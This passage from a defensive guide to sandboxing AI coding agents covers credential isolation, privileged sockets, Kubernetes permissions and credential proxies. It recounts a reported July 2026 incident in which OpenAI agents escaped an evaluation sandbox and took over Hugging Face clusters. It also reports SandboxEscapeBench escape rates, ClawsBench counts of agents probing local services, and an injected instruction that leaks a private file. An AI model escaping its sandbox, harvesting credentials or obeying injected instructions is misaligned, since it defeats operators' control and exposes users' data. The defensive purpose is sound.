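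A network rule that blocks the metadata service has to sit outside the sandbox and cover AWS's separate IPv6 metadata address if it is enabled. On Google Cloud, the metadata address also handles DNS queries, so blocking it completely can break name lookups. A web proxy on the host needs its own rule blocking the address. Otherwise code in the sandbox could reach the metadata service through the proxy, and the hop limit would not prevent this because the reply only has to reach the host.

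Blocking the address can also break legitimate programs. Convox warns that an application may depend on the metadata service without its owner knowing, because AWS's library uses it automatically. Convox recommends listing how each application gets its credentials and trying the block on a test system first.

Finally, each sandbox that needs cloud access should have its own identity. If ten sandboxes share a role that can read ten customers' buckets, hostile code in any of them can read all of those buckets. Cloud logs also show only the shared role, which makes it hard to tell which sandbox misused it. A per-pod identity does not solve this if all ten pods use the same service account. Separate identities take more work to create and remove, but the operator can revoke one without stopping the other nine jobs.

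Monitoring is a weak substitute for these measures. Microsoft points out that AI workloads on Azure call the metadata service for ordinary reasons, so a request from a compromised pod looks routine.

### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had left their evaluation sandbox through a flaw in package-registry software, OpenAI later reported. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, traced the entry to the system that processes users' datasets. The company published a detailed timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. Delinea's *Every credential was a read* (2026) goes through that timeline credential by credential. Delinea sells credential-management products, so it has an interest in this reading, but it quotes the timeline closely.

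The agents got their first credentials from a worker pod's environment variables, which included AWS keys and a fixed password for an internal database. They did this through a flaw that let them read local files, before they could run code on the worker. They later used the password to access the database. Hugging Face found no changes to the database and no sign of bulk copying.

The agents had also tried to make the worker fetch the metadata address. According to Elastic, a security software company, those attempts failed because the worker accepted only approved web addresses. That check no longer mattered once the agents could run code in the pod. They read the pod's service-account token and got temporary credentials for the node's role from the metadata service.

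The role's cloud permissions were fairly narrow. AWS refused every request to change cloud resources, and 84 operations on the credential store and cluster keys also failed. The agents had sent the destructive requests in a test mode that makes no changes, so the refusals did more to block further access than to prevent damage. But the Kubernetes cluster accepted the same credentials as proof that the agents were the node. The agents used that identity to obtain 24-hour tokens for a storage component with much wider rights in the cluster. A role with few cloud permissions can be dangerous if another system accepts its credentials.

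With these tokens and control of the node, the agents read the cluster's stored secrets, including one object that held 136 keys. Hugging Face wrote of this object, "Everything that follows, on this day and the next, descends from it." One of its keys let the agents join the company's private network. Another belonged to an access broker, an internal service that connects clients to Hugging Face's clusters.

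The company had given the broker one credential for all of those clusters and placed it in `system:masters`, a Kubernetes group with unrestricted rights. The agents used it to become administrators of two clusters within one second, then reached most of the clusters that accepted it. According to Hatagale, the agents took about thirteen hours to go from running code in one pod to administering several clusters. If each cluster had had its own limited credential, stealing one would not have given them access to the others.

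The known effect on customers was small. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's finding that the agents accessed five customer datasets, which appeared to contain challenges and solutions from security benchmarks. The agents also read some records of search queries. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* cautions that this account came from Hugging Face itself and that no outside forensic report had yet confirmed it.

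Hugging Face closed the flaws in its dataset processing and blocked the metadata service for all pods. Delinea calls that block the most valuable single fix in the chain. The block would have cut off the agents' route to the node's identity, but they would still have had the AWS keys, the database password and the pod's token. Hugging Face also moved more workloads to their own identities, shut down the broker's shared connector to rebuild it, and tightened the rules on which pods its clusters would start. It promised to flag tokens used from unexpected places, since the agents had used the node's credentials from two outside hosting providers.

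Replacing credentials was the largest job. Hugging Face rotated all the tokens and keys its infrastructure used, even on clusters the agents had never accessed, and rebuilt one core cluster from scratch. Delinea attributes the scale of this work to long-lived, shared credentials, which made it impossible to prove which systems the agents had not accessed.

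## Control sockets, cluster APIs and tools outside the sandbox

Code in a sandbox can damage the host without escaping if a more privileged program outside carries out its requests. The sandbox restricts what its own processes can read, write and contact, but it doesn't restrict the outside program, which acts with its own privileges. A privileged interface is a socket, API or tool that acts with more privileges than the sandboxed code that calls it.

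Many of these interfaces are Unix sockets, which appear as files and let programs on the same machine exchange messages. An operator can mount one into a container as easily as a directory. Mounting the socket read-only does not make it safe, because code can still send requests through it. Blocking the container's network doesn't stop these requests either, because Unix sockets don't use the network.

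### The container engine's socket

Suppose the tests in the bug-fix job need a database, which the project normally starts in a container. The agent then needs a container engine such as Docker. Operators often provide one by mounting the host engine's socket into the sandbox.

Docker's engine is a background program, or daemon, that runs as root by default. Anyone who controls it can start a container with read and write access to the host's entire filesystem, so Docker advises letting only trusted users control the daemon. Hostile code with access to the daemon's control socket effectively has root access to the host, however strict the sandbox's other limits are.

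The daemon can also accept requests over the network. Docker warns that containers on the same host may still be able to reach it even when a firewall blocks other machines. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from OpenAI's 2024 tests of its o1 model. During a security exercise, the model found a Docker API that the evaluators had exposed by mistake, and used it to start containers and read protected files.

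The most complete substitute is a separate engine for each sandbox. Docker's *Why MicroVMs* describes this design in Docker's own sandboxes, where each agent has a private daemon inside its microVM. The agent can build and run containers, and even be root in the virtual machine, without access to the host's daemon. The drawback is duplicated storage, because Docker's sandboxes don't share downloaded images.

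If the agent only needs to build images, a build service outside the sandbox can accept source code and return the finished image. The service has to isolate each build because the build steps are also untrusted code.

Another option is a filtered socket, where an intermediary passes on harmless requests, such as listing containers, and refuses the rest. The filter is much harder to write if the agent may create containers, because a single setting in the request can mount a host directory in the container. Docker gives a similar warning about web servers that create containers for their users.

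Docker can also run in rootless mode, where the daemon runs as an ordinary user instead of root. Hostile code that controls the daemon then gets only that user's rights. If that user is the developer, the code can still read the developer's SSH keys, so the daemon needs its own account.

### Permissions in the Kubernetes API

An agent that works with a Kubernetes cluster may need to start a test job and read its logs. It does this through the Kubernetes API, usually with the service-account token described in the previous section. The account's role determines which requests the API accepts, and some permissions give much more power than their names suggest. The examples below come from Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices*. A namespace is a named division of a cluster.

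| Permission | What it also allows |
|---|---|
| Create pods in a namespace | Use of any secret and any service account in that namespace |
| List secrets | Reading the secrets' contents |
| Read access to `nodes/proxy` | Running commands in every pod on the node, without an entry in the audit log |
| Create persistent volumes | Giving a pod access to a node's filesystem |
| Create service-account tokens | Obtaining tokens for other existing accounts |
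| Change a namespace's labels | Choosing a weaker security policy for its pods |

A test job is most likely to need permission to create pods. The operator can make this safer by giving the job its own namespace and a role that applies only there. The operator can also apply Kubernetes's built-in Restricted standard, which rejects pods that request privileged access to the node. It doesn't stop a pod from using the namespace's secrets, so the namespace should contain no secret or powerful service account that the agent isn't meant to use.

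The Kubernetes documentation also advises operators not to run pods with powerful accounts on the same nodes as untrusted pods. Otherwise, code that escapes from a sandbox to its node could take the tokens of the other pods there.

A service outside the sandbox can often start the job for the agent. The operator writes a fixed template for the test pod, and the agent supplies only the commit to test. The service returns the logs, so the agent needs no cluster permissions.

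### Services on the host's local address

Developers often run databases, web servers and administration pages on 127.0.0.1, an address that normally only programs on the same machine can contact, so many of these services have no password. Programs in a process sandbox without its own network, or in a container that shares the host's network, can reach all of them. The bug-fix agent may need the test database, but the same access could also let it use an administration page that runs commands on the host.

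A container with its own network has a separate local address, but it can often reach the host through the virtual bridge. It can then connect to any service that listens on all of the host's addresses. While Marchand and colleagues were developing their escape tests, models twice escaped by logging in to the surrounding virtual machine over this internal network with default credentials.

*ClawsBench* (2026), which tests office agents in simulated workspaces, counted direct calls to local services as one sign that an agent was trying to exceed its sandbox. GPT-5.4 made 1,471 such calls in Codex but 25 in OpenClaw, another agent runtime. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made 377 in OpenClaw and none in Claude Code. The counts don't measure how many calls did harm, but they suggest that an operator can't predict this behaviour from the model alone.

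The safest substitute is a disposable copy of the service inside the sandbox. If the agent has to use the host's copy, the operator can forward only that service's port and block the host's other addresses. The service should still require a password that grants limited rights.

### How often models exploit these weaknesses

Marchand and colleagues at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built SandboxEscapeBench to measure whether models can break out of containers. Its 18 scenarios cover three layers: four concern orchestration (Kubernetes and related tools), eight concern the container runtime and its settings, and six concern the host's kernel. The researchers deliberately put a known weakness in each scenario.

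The test container runs inside a virtual machine, so a model that escapes is still isolated from the real host. The researchers let the model run shell commands and tell it to read a file on the virtual machine, but they don't tell it which weakness to look for. An attempt succeeds only if the model submits the exact text of that file.

The researchers first tested nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek, with five attempts per scenario and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. They later added Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5, with a limit of 100 million tokens. The table shows success rates for five of the thirteen models. The last three rows are averages calculated from the paper's results for individual scenarios.

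| Class of weakness | Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5 | Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed container socket | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Cluster role that can create pods | 20% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Flawed service on the host's local address | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| All orchestration scenarios | 5% | 25% | 25% | 30% | 65% |
| All runtime scenarios | 25% | 73% | 75% | 78% | 93% |
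| All kernel scenarios | 17% | 33% | 37% | 70% | 87% |

Twelve of the thirteen models escaped through the exposed socket on every attempt, and the smallest, GPT-5-nano, did so three times out of five. Operators should therefore expect that even a weak model can escape through a mounted Docker socket. Each model's rate is a rough estimate because it is based on only five attempts.

In the original tests, success rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each tenfold increase in the budget raised success by a similar amount. Many attempts cost only about a dollar, so an attacker could afford to make many of them. A failure at a small budget is therefore weak evidence that a sandbox is safe.

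AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, a summary of the first results, reported that no model had solved the hardest scenarios. Mythos Preview has since solved every scenario at least once and succeeded in 84% of attempts overall, compared with about half for Opus 4.5. However, Mythos Preview had forty times as many tokens per attempt, which may explain part of the difference. In all 14 of its failed attempts, the sandbox crashed, which the researchers counted as a failure.

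These rates measure escapes from containers to which the researchers had added weaknesses, so they don't give the chance that an agent will escape from a well-configured one. The researchers also told the models to escape and had no monitoring to stop an attack. They tested only known weaknesses and did not include escapes from virtual machines. However, AISI notes that exposed sockets and excessive privileges easily arise in developer tools and hastily built prototypes.

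An agent's ability to escape a sandbox is also different from its willingness to do harm. The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) contrasts SandboxEscapeBench with RedCode, which tests whether agents will run or write code already known to be risky. Across 19 models, agents refused risky operating-system actions more often than code with subtle bugs.

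### SSH and signing agents

An SSH agent is a background program (not an AI system) that holds a developer's private keys in memory. When a program needs to log in to a server, it sends the SSH agent a request through a Unix socket and receives a signature that proves possession of the key. The bug-fix job might use this socket to push to its repository. Some development tools, such as Visual Studio Code's container feature, forward a running SSH agent's socket into the container by default.

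Code in the sandbox can't copy the private key through this socket, but it can request signatures while the socket is available. If production servers also accept the key, hostile code can log in to any of them it can reach over the network.

A narrower substitute is a separate SSH agent that holds one key for one repository, which GitHub and similar services call a deploy key. A deploy key may still allow pushes to every branch, so the repository needs its own rule to protect the main branch. OpenSSH, the most common SSH software, can also limit a key to certain servers, remove it from the agent after a set time, or ask the user to confirm each use.

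Signing agents work similarly for commits and software releases. The task may need one signed commit, but access to the signing agent could let hostile code sign a malicious release in the developer's name. It is safer for a person or release service to check and sign the commit after it leaves the sandbox. If the AI agent has to request a signature during the job, the confirmation prompt should appear outside the sandbox and show what the key will sign, because a person who sees only the key's name can't tell a bug fix from a malicious release.

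### Browser and desktop sessions

A coding agent may need a browser to check that a page works. If the operator connects the agent to the developer's normal browser through a debugging or automation interface, it can act in every account the developer is logged in to. It may also be able to read the cookies that keep those logins active. Multi-factor authentication usually offers little protection here because the developer has already completed it.

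Access to the desktop can be just as broad. On Linux desktops that use the older X11 display system, a connected program can often read keystrokes meant for other windows and send its own. Other desktop interfaces can give access to the clipboard or an unlocked password store.

A new browser inside the sandbox with an empty profile is enough for the page test. If the page requires a login, the operator can create a test account with no access to real data. Graphical programs can use a virtual display that shows only the sandbox's windows.

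### Tool servers, hooks and editor extensions

Some tools that an agent uses run outside its sandbox by design. A local MCP server may run under the developer's account, and a remote one may run on another company's machines. The sandbox doesn't control which credentials these servers hold or which addresses they can contact, but the agent chooses when to call them and with what arguments. Editor extensions that offer the agent tools are similar, since they often have access to the developer's files and saved logins.

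Hooks give the agent less direct control because they run at set events, but sandboxed code may be able to change what they do. NVIDIA points out that hook settings and the settings that start local MCP servers both contain shell commands. If the agent can edit these files in the project directory, it can plant a command in them, as it could in a shell's startup file. Once such a change reaches the shared repository, it can affect everyone who clones the repository.

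NVIDIA therefore recommends that the sandbox block all changes to agent configuration files, even inside the project, and that the agent's software offer no way to approve an exception. The developer has to edit the files by hand. NVIDIA also recommends running the whole editor in a sandbox, along with its hooks and tool servers, under a separate user account where possible. This takes more work to set up. A tool server that needs a powerful credential should still run outside that sandbox, because the agent's code may otherwise be able to read the credential.

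A flaw in a tool server can let the agent do more than the server was designed to allow. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) warns that tool servers reachable over the network create the same risk as the package proxy through which OpenAI's agents escaped in July 2026. Each server needs regular security updates and its own limits on outgoing connections.

### A confused deputy in the bug-fix job

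Suppose the operator gives the bug-fix agent a Git tool through an MCP server on the developer's laptop. The server holds the developer's personal token, but the sandbox has no token and no connection to the code-hosting service. The bug report contains an injected instruction to copy a configuration file from another private repository into the fix.

The agent follows the instruction by calling the tool with the other repository's name. The server returns the file because the token permits it. The agent then uses the same tool to push the file to the bug-fix branch, where the outsider can read it if they have access to that repository. The sandbox has worked as designed, and the code-hosting service receives only valid requests that appear to come from the developer.

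The server is a confused deputy, like the compiler in Hardy's story, because it combines the developer's authority with a repository name that an outsider chose. Anthropic recommends a version of this design in which the MCP server forwards commands to a Git proxy on the host, and the proxy adds the credential. This prevents the misuse only if the server or proxy also restricts the commands.

The operator can set the repository and branch when the server starts, so the agent supplies only the commits. The server's token should cover only that repository, in case the server's checks contain a mistake. If the agent later needs another repository, the server can prompt the developer for approval outside the sandbox, showing the repository's name and the requested operation.

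The server should also keep its own copy of the repository instead of running Git in the agent's working directory. A repository's local configuration can name programs for Git to run, so hostile code could use that directory to start a program on the laptop.

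## Short-lived credentials issued to the sandbox

Some programs in a sandbox need a real credential. For example, if the bug-fix agent pushes its fix with an ordinary Git program, that program has to log in to the code-hosting service. The operator can limit the risk by giving the sandbox a credential that covers only this job and expires soon.

A sandbox usually gets its short-lived credentials from an issuer, a program outside the sandbox that uses the operator's long-lived credentials to obtain temporary ones. Unlike a cloud metadata service, an issuer can check what each job needs before it returns a credential.

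### How the sandbox gets a token

For the bug-fix job, issuance could work as follows:

1. The platform starts the sandbox and records which job it belongs to.
2. When the sandbox requests a token, the platform attests the workload. In other words, it uses evidence that the code can't forge to establish which running program or sandbox sent the request.
3. The issuer looks up the job and finds that it may push to one repository.
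4. The issuer obtains a token with that right and an expiry time, and passes it to the sandbox.

SPIFFE is an open standard for the identities that attestation produces, and SPIRE is software that implements it. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes a central server and a helper program on every machine. The helper first proves to the server which machine it runs on. On AWS, it sends an identity document issued by AWS, and the server checks the document with AWS.

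A program then requests its identity from the helper through a local Unix socket. The helper gets the program's process ID from the kernel and looks up properties such as its user account or its Kubernetes service account. It compares these with entries that the operator had registered and returns the identity from the matching entry as a signed certificate or token.

The program doesn't need a password to get its credential, so the operator doesn't have to put an initial secret in the sandbox. If no platform can identify the machine, SPIRE accepts a single-use join token, which a trusted startup program can use before any untrusted code runs.

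Attestation identifies a process but not its purpose. If the registered entry names only a service account, a malicious dependency in the same pod gets the same identity as the test runner. Edera's *Workload identity with SPIFFE and SPIRE* describes a similar case in a product that runs containers in isolated zones. One of the properties available there matches every caller in a zone. Operators should assume that any program in the sandbox can use the sandbox's identity.

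### Limiting what a token can do

Three limits matter most: the token's audience, its expiry time, and its scope, which is the set of operations it permits.

GitHub can issue suitable tokens through a GitHub App, an integration that an account owner installs on chosen repositories. The issuer authenticates as the app and requests an installation token, which expires after one hour. The issuer can limit the token to specific repositories and permissions. If it sets neither limit, the token covers every repository in the installation with all of the app's permissions.

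Neither list can include a branch, so the main branch needs its own protection, as it does with a deploy key. The app's private key has to stay with the issuer, because code with the key can request tokens for every repository in the installation.

In April 2026, GitHub (2026) began to replace its 40-character installation tokens with signed tokens of about 520 characters. Operators who remove tokens from logs by matching the old pattern should check that their filter catches the new ones.

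AWS offers a similar limit for its roles. When the issuer requests temporary credentials for a role, it can attach a session policy. The credentials then permit only what both policies allow:

session permissions = role permissions ∩ session policy

In an example from AWS's *Permissions for AssumeRole, AssumeRoleWithSAML, and AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity*, a role can list, read, write and delete the objects in a bucket, but the session policy leaves out deletion, so the temporary credentials can't delete anything. One role that can read all of the team's test buckets could therefore serve many jobs, with each job's session policy naming a single bucket. The issuer has to assume the role itself, because sandbox code that can assume it directly can leave out the session policy.

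Role credentials last one hour by default and at least 15 minutes, according to AWS. The operator can raise the maximum for a role to 12 hours. However, AWS's *Methods to assume a role* gives a one-hour limit when a program uses one role's credentials to assume another, as an issuer running in AWS might do.

A very narrow scope can make a credential safe enough to leave in the sandbox. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* describes an environment key that agent-generated code can read. The key only lets an environment connect to OpenAI's service, while the application key that can start sessions and call models stays outside. OpenAI also warns that a secrets manager doesn't protect a secret once the operator injects it into the sandbox.

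### Exchanging one token for another

Services from different companies need a common way to turn a broad token into a narrow one. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines one for OAuth.

The issuer sends a request to an authorization server, the service that creates tokens. The request includes a subject token, which identifies the person the work is done for, and can include an actor token, which identifies the program doing it. It can also name the target service and the scope of access. If its policy permits the request, the server returns a new token. In the specification's main example, the new token works for a single back-end service and lasts 60 seconds.

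A request that names several services can include too many rights, because every scope applies at every service. If the issuer requests "read" and "write" for both the repository and the bucket, the request includes permission to write to the bucket, which the job doesn't need. The issuer can avoid this by making a separate request for each service.

The exchange normally leaves the original token valid. It also creates no lasting link between the two tokens, so revoking the first may not affect the second. Jones and colleagues warn that if the server doesn't authenticate the program making the request, anyone with a stolen token can exchange it for others. It is safest for the issuer to make the exchange outside the sandbox and pass in only the new token.

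### Recording both the user and the agent

If the agent uses the developer's own token, the code-hosting service can't tell the agent's actions from the developer's. The token exchange specification calls this impersonation. The alternative is delegation, where the token identifies both parties. A delegated token for the bug-fix job might contain these fields:

| Field | Example value | Meaning |
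|---|---|---|
| `aud` | The code-hosting service | Who should accept the token |
| `scope` | Push to the project's repository | What the token permits |
| `exp` | 15:00 today | When it expires |
| `sub` | The developer | For whom the agent acts |
| `act` | The bug-fix agent, job 482 | Who is acting |

If this agent passes part of its work to a second agent, the next token can name the second agent as the current actor and keep the first inside its `act` field. Services must base access decisions only on the current actor and the token's main fields, not on earlier actors, which are kept as a record.

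A service can apply stricter rules when a token names an agent. For example, it could let the developer push to the main branch but refuse the same push from the agent. The developer's token can contain a `may_act` field, which names a party that may act for the developer. The authorization server can use this field to refuse a token exchange requested by any other party.

Services don't yet use these fields consistently. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes that `sub` always identify the person who gave permission, `act` the agent that uses it, and a third field the registered software. The proposal is an individual draft and has not been adopted as a standard.

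A GitHub App installation token authenticates as the app, so the issuer should keep its own log of which developer and job received each token. Neither a log nor an `act` field shows why the agent acted. If a malicious dependency uses the token, its requests appear to come from the agent.

### How much a short lifetime helps

If a thief is equally likely to copy a credential at any moment in its lifetime, the copy will work for half that lifetime on average. For a key that the operator replaces every 90 days, that is 45 days, which is 2,160 times as long as the 30 minutes for a one-hour token.

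| Lifetime | Average time left after theft | Reduction compared with 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 45 days | None |
| 12 hours | 6 hours | 180 times |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 2,160 times |
| 15 minutes | 7.5 minutes | 8,640 times |

A short lifetime helps most when someone finds a credential long after it leaked. A token in a build log, a disk snapshot or an old image layer is useless if it expired months ago.

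Shortening a token's lifetime doesn't proportionally reduce the risk from hostile code in the sandbox, because a program can use a token within seconds. Suppose an attack needs ten seconds and the code takes the token at a random moment in its lifetime. The chance that enough time remains is 99.7% for a one-hour token (1 − 10/3,600) and 83% for a 60-second token.

The calculation also depends on the thief getting only one token. If the sandbox can renew its token, hostile code usually can too, and it can wait for a new token that is valid for a full hour. In an eight-hour session, code that takes control after the first hour has access for the other seven. If it copies a token just before the session ends, that token could work elsewhere for almost another hour.

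The issuer can reduce this risk by setting a deadline for the whole job and refusing renewals after it. If the deadline is less than the usual hour away when a token is issued, the issuer can also make that token expire at the deadline, provided the service permits such a short lifetime.

Issuing the token later also helps. The bug-fix job needs permission to push only after the tests finish, so the issuer can withhold the push token until then. The agent's files should move to a fresh sandbox for the push, because a hostile process started during the tests may still be running in the old one. The new sandbox must not run the project's code, including any commands Git would run from the repository's configuration.

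Very short lifetimes can interrupt legitimate work. If the test suite runs for 80 minutes and reads the bucket throughout, a one-hour token will expire before the tests finish. The issuer then has to provide a replacement, and the programs have to load it.

### Binding a token to a private key

Most tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has a copy. A sender-constrained token works only for a client that can also prove it has a particular private key.

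One way to do this is mutual TLS. TLS encrypts web connections, and normally only the server proves its identity with a certificate. In mutual TLS, the client does too. The authorization server ties the token to the client's certificate, and the service rejects the token if the connection uses a different certificate. A certificate from SPIRE can be used for this if the authorization server and the service both support it.

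Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, define another method, for cases where mutual TLS is unavailable or inconvenient. The specification, RFC 9449, works like this:

1. The client creates a pair of keys. When it requests a token, it sends the public key in a proof signed with the private key.
2. The authorization server ties the new token to that public key.
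3. For each later request, the client signs a new proof that contains the request's type and address, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the token.
4. The service checks the proof and refuses the request if the key or any of these details is wrong.

Someone who finds only the token in a log can't use it. The protection also stops a dishonest service that receives a token from using it at another service. Audience limits can prevent that too, but Fett and colleagues report that many deployments found them too cumbersome.

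Neither method stops hostile code in the sandbox from using the token if the private key is also there. If the key is in a readable file, the code can copy both the key and the token and use them anywhere. A hardware module or a separate process can prevent the key from being copied, but hostile code can still request signatures, as it can with an SSH agent.

With DPoP, the code can prepare proofs with future dates and send them out with the token. The service can prevent this by requiring each proof to include a recent, unpredictable value chosen by the service. Without such a value, the proofs work until the token expires, so Fett and colleagues recommend short-lived tokens in that case.

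Even this measure doesn't stop the code from making new proofs while the sandbox is online. The code can use them there or send them straight to an attacker's machine. A DPoP proof also doesn't cover the body of a request, so the same proof is valid whether the request contains a harmless commit or a backdoor.

### Secrets that only the setup phase receives

The sandbox needs some credentials only during setup. If the bug-fix project uses private packages, for example, the sandbox needs a registry token to download them but may not need it afterwards. The platform can provide the token for setup and remove it before the agent starts.

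OpenAI's Codex cloud makes secrets available only during setup, according to the mid-2026 version of OpenAI's *Cloud environments*. Codex creates a container, checks out the repository, and runs the operator's setup script, which has internet access and can read the configured secrets. Codex removes the secrets before the agent phase, when internet access is also off by default. Ordinary environment variables remain available throughout, so the agent can read a key that the operator enters as a variable.

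The platform removes its own copy of the secret, but a setup script may have saved other copies. Codex runs the script in a separate shell session, so exported variables don't reach the agent unless the script also writes them to the shell's startup file, `~/.bashrc`.

Common setup scripts can also leave credentials behind. One in *Codex Cloud Environments* (Vaughan, 2026) uses `npm config set` to add an npm token to npm's configuration. The shell replaces the variable's name with its value first, so npm saves the token itself. In the forum thread *Codex (Cloud) Secret Injection*, a user describes a script that adds a GitHub token to Git's global configuration so that private dependencies will download. Unless the script deletes these settings, the agent can read the tokens after Codex has removed the original secrets. Anthropic lists npm's `.npmrc` and Python's `.pypirc` among the files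 to exclude or clean before giving an agent access to a directory.

Codex caches the prepared container for up to 12 hours, so if the setup script saved a token in a file, each task that starts from the cache gets a copy. On Business and Enterprise plans, everyone with access to the environment shares the cache. Codex discards the cache when someone changes the setup script or a secret.

The setup phase may also run hostile code. During installation, a malicious package could read the registry token from the environment and send it over the setup phase's internet connection before the token is removed.

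A safer setup script downloads the packages with their installation commands disabled, removes the token, and only then lets the packages run code. It should finish by searching the home directory, the project and the package caches for the token's value. A plain text search can miss encoded copies, so the script should also delete the login settings it created. Using a token that expires soon after the download also helps, since any copy in the cache will then be useless for most of the 12 hours.

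Some jobs need a secret during the agent phase. In *Codex best practices for persistent secrets*, another forum thread, a user has a Python program that calls several language models whenever it runs. A setup-only secret won't work for it. If he uses environment variables instead, the agent can read his keys. He could use a limited test key or keep the real key in a proxy outside the sandbox.

### Revoking access when the task ends

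Destroying a sandbox doesn't cancel tokens that code has already copied out of it, so the issuer should also revoke them. How to revoke a token depends on the service that issued it.

GitHub (2020) introduced a way to revoke a GitHub App installation token through its API. Its 2026 notice about the new token format doesn't mention revocation, so operators who rely on this feature should revoke a test token and confirm that GitHub then rejects it.

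AWS's temporary credentials remain valid until they expire, so an operator who wants to end access sooner has to change what the credentials permit. AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* explains that AWS checks permissions on every request, although a change may take a few minutes to apply. AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* describes how the operator can also deny all requests that use credentials issued before a chosen time.

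If the operator applies that rule to a shared role, legitimate jobs in every sandbox that uses the role have to obtain new credentials.

A system outside AWS may report that it has revoked AWS credentials when they still work. In the forum post *Revoke Lease for an AWS Assume Role Secret*, a user of Vault, a program that stores and issues secrets, revoked temporary credentials for an AWS role. Vault reported success, but the credentials still worked. This is only one user's report, but it is consistent with AWS's rules. Similarly, AWS notes that when an employee leaves, their role session can continue for up to 12 hours after the company disables their login.

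When a task ends, the issuer should first stop granting new tokens for it. The platform can then destroy the sandbox, and the issuer can revoke the tokens that are still valid. If the issuer revokes them first, hostile code may request more.

Revocation doesn't undo what hostile code has already done. If the token allowed the code to create a deploy key or another user account, the new credential will still work. The issuer should leave such permissions out of the token's scope. An operator who suspects misuse should check the service's audit log for credentials created during the job.

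## Keeping the credential outside the sandbox

A thief can use a short-lived token only until it expires, but code in the sandbox can still copy it. To prevent this, the operator can keep the real credential in a program outside the sandbox, usually a credential-injecting proxy. The proxy receives the agent's web requests and adds the credential to those the operator has approved. The sandbox often holds a placeholder, a worthless value that the proxy replaces with the real credential.

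### How a proxy adds a credential

Suppose the bug-fix agent has pushed its branch and needs to open a pull request, which proposes merging the branch into the main one. A proxy could handle the request as follows:

1. The operator sets the `GH_TOKEN` variable in the sandbox to a placeholder. The agent's script puts that value in the request's `Authorization` header, as it would with a real token.
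2. The sandbox's network delivers the request to the proxy.
3. The proxy decrypts the request by presenting its own certificate for `api.github.com`. This is called TLS interception. The script accepts the certificate because the operator has made the sandbox trust the proxy's certificate authority (CA), which signed it.
4. The proxy compares the request's host, method and path with its rules. The method is the type of request, such as GET to read something or POST to create it.
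5. If a rule matches, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the real token.
6. The proxy opens a second encrypted connection, checks GitHub's real certificate and forwards the request.
7. The proxy removes any copy of the token from GitHub's response and passes the response to the script.

The request leaves the sandbox like this:

```
POST /repos/example-co/shop/pulls HTTP/1.1
Host: api.github.com
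Authorization: Bearer placeholder-job-482

{"title": "Fix rounding error", "head": "fix-482", "base": "main"}
```

GitHub receives this:

```
POST /repos/example-co/shop/pulls HTTP/1.1
Host: api.github.com
Authorization: Bearer [the real token]

{"title": "Fix rounding error", "head": "fix-482", "base": "main"}
```

*Credential Bindings*, the sandbox documentation from Kubernetes tool maker Lens, describes the same steps, up to forwarding the request. Fewer products remove credentials from the response.

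The operator has to force traffic through the proxy, because hostile code can ignore a variable such as `HTTPS_PROXY`. simedw's *How to force AI agents to use an egress proxy* describes a firewall that drops every packet from the sandbox unless it is addressed to the proxy. Code that bypassed an optional proxy would have only the placeholder for the GitHub token, but it could send the private source code anywhere.

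Programs also look for trusted certificates in different places. simedw sets five environment variables to cover the common ones, and if any of those variables is missing, some program will reject the proxy's certificate. An agent may then turn off certificate checks to get past the error, and that change can end up in the code it writes for the project.

The rules can be much narrower than a list of hosts. Loganathan (2026), in *How Auth Proxy secures network access for LangSmith agent sandboxes*, gives an example rule that adds a GitHub token only to requests for `/user` and paths under `/repos/`. A configuration in Grepular's *Auth Proxy Injection for LLMs* adds the token only to GET and HEAD requests, which read data, and other requests go out without it.

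The proxy can also refuse a request. In NVIDIA's *Grant GitHub Push Access to a Sandboxed Agent*, the default policy permits reads from GitHub, and the proxy blocks a push before it reaches GitHub. But the tutorial has the user paste a personal access token into the conversation, which puts the token in the model's context, where the proxy can't protect it.

### Where the real value may appear

Some proxies add the credential to every matching request, whether or not the sandbox sent a placeholder. In sandboxes from the hosting company Vercel, the added header overwrites any header of the same name, so code can't send its own credential in that header. Other proxies only replace placeholders they find in the request, so the operator has to decide which parts of the request they should search.

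Replacing placeholders in request bodies is dangerous. Suppose hostile code posts the placeholder as a comment on a public GitHub issue. A proxy that replaced placeholders everywhere would publish the real token in the comment, even though the request went to the approved host. According to Docker's *Manage credentials* documentation, Docker Sandboxes makes the replacement only in chosen request headers.

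Some services require the credential in the URL. The open-source code in nono_proxy's *reverse.rs* can also put it there, either in a query parameter or in the path, where the messaging service Telegram expects it. Servers commonly log URLs, so the operator should permit this only for those services.

The proxy also needs a rule for placeholders on their way to other hosts. microsandbox's *Sandboxes that lie about their secrets* describes four responses:

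- If the host is approved for that credential, the proxy replaces the placeholder.
- If the agent is uploading a record of its session to a logging service, the placeholder can pass through unchanged.
- If the host is unknown, the proxy blocks the request.
- If an install script in a release build tries to send a package-publishing token to an unknown host, the proxy ends the sandbox, because nobody should trust what that build produces.

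A placeholder can also serve as an alarm. microsandbox names each placeholder after its variable, such as `$MSB_OPENAI_API_KEY`. This makes logs easier to read, but it also shows an outsider which credentials the sandbox can use, which a random placeholder would not.

### Four designs in use

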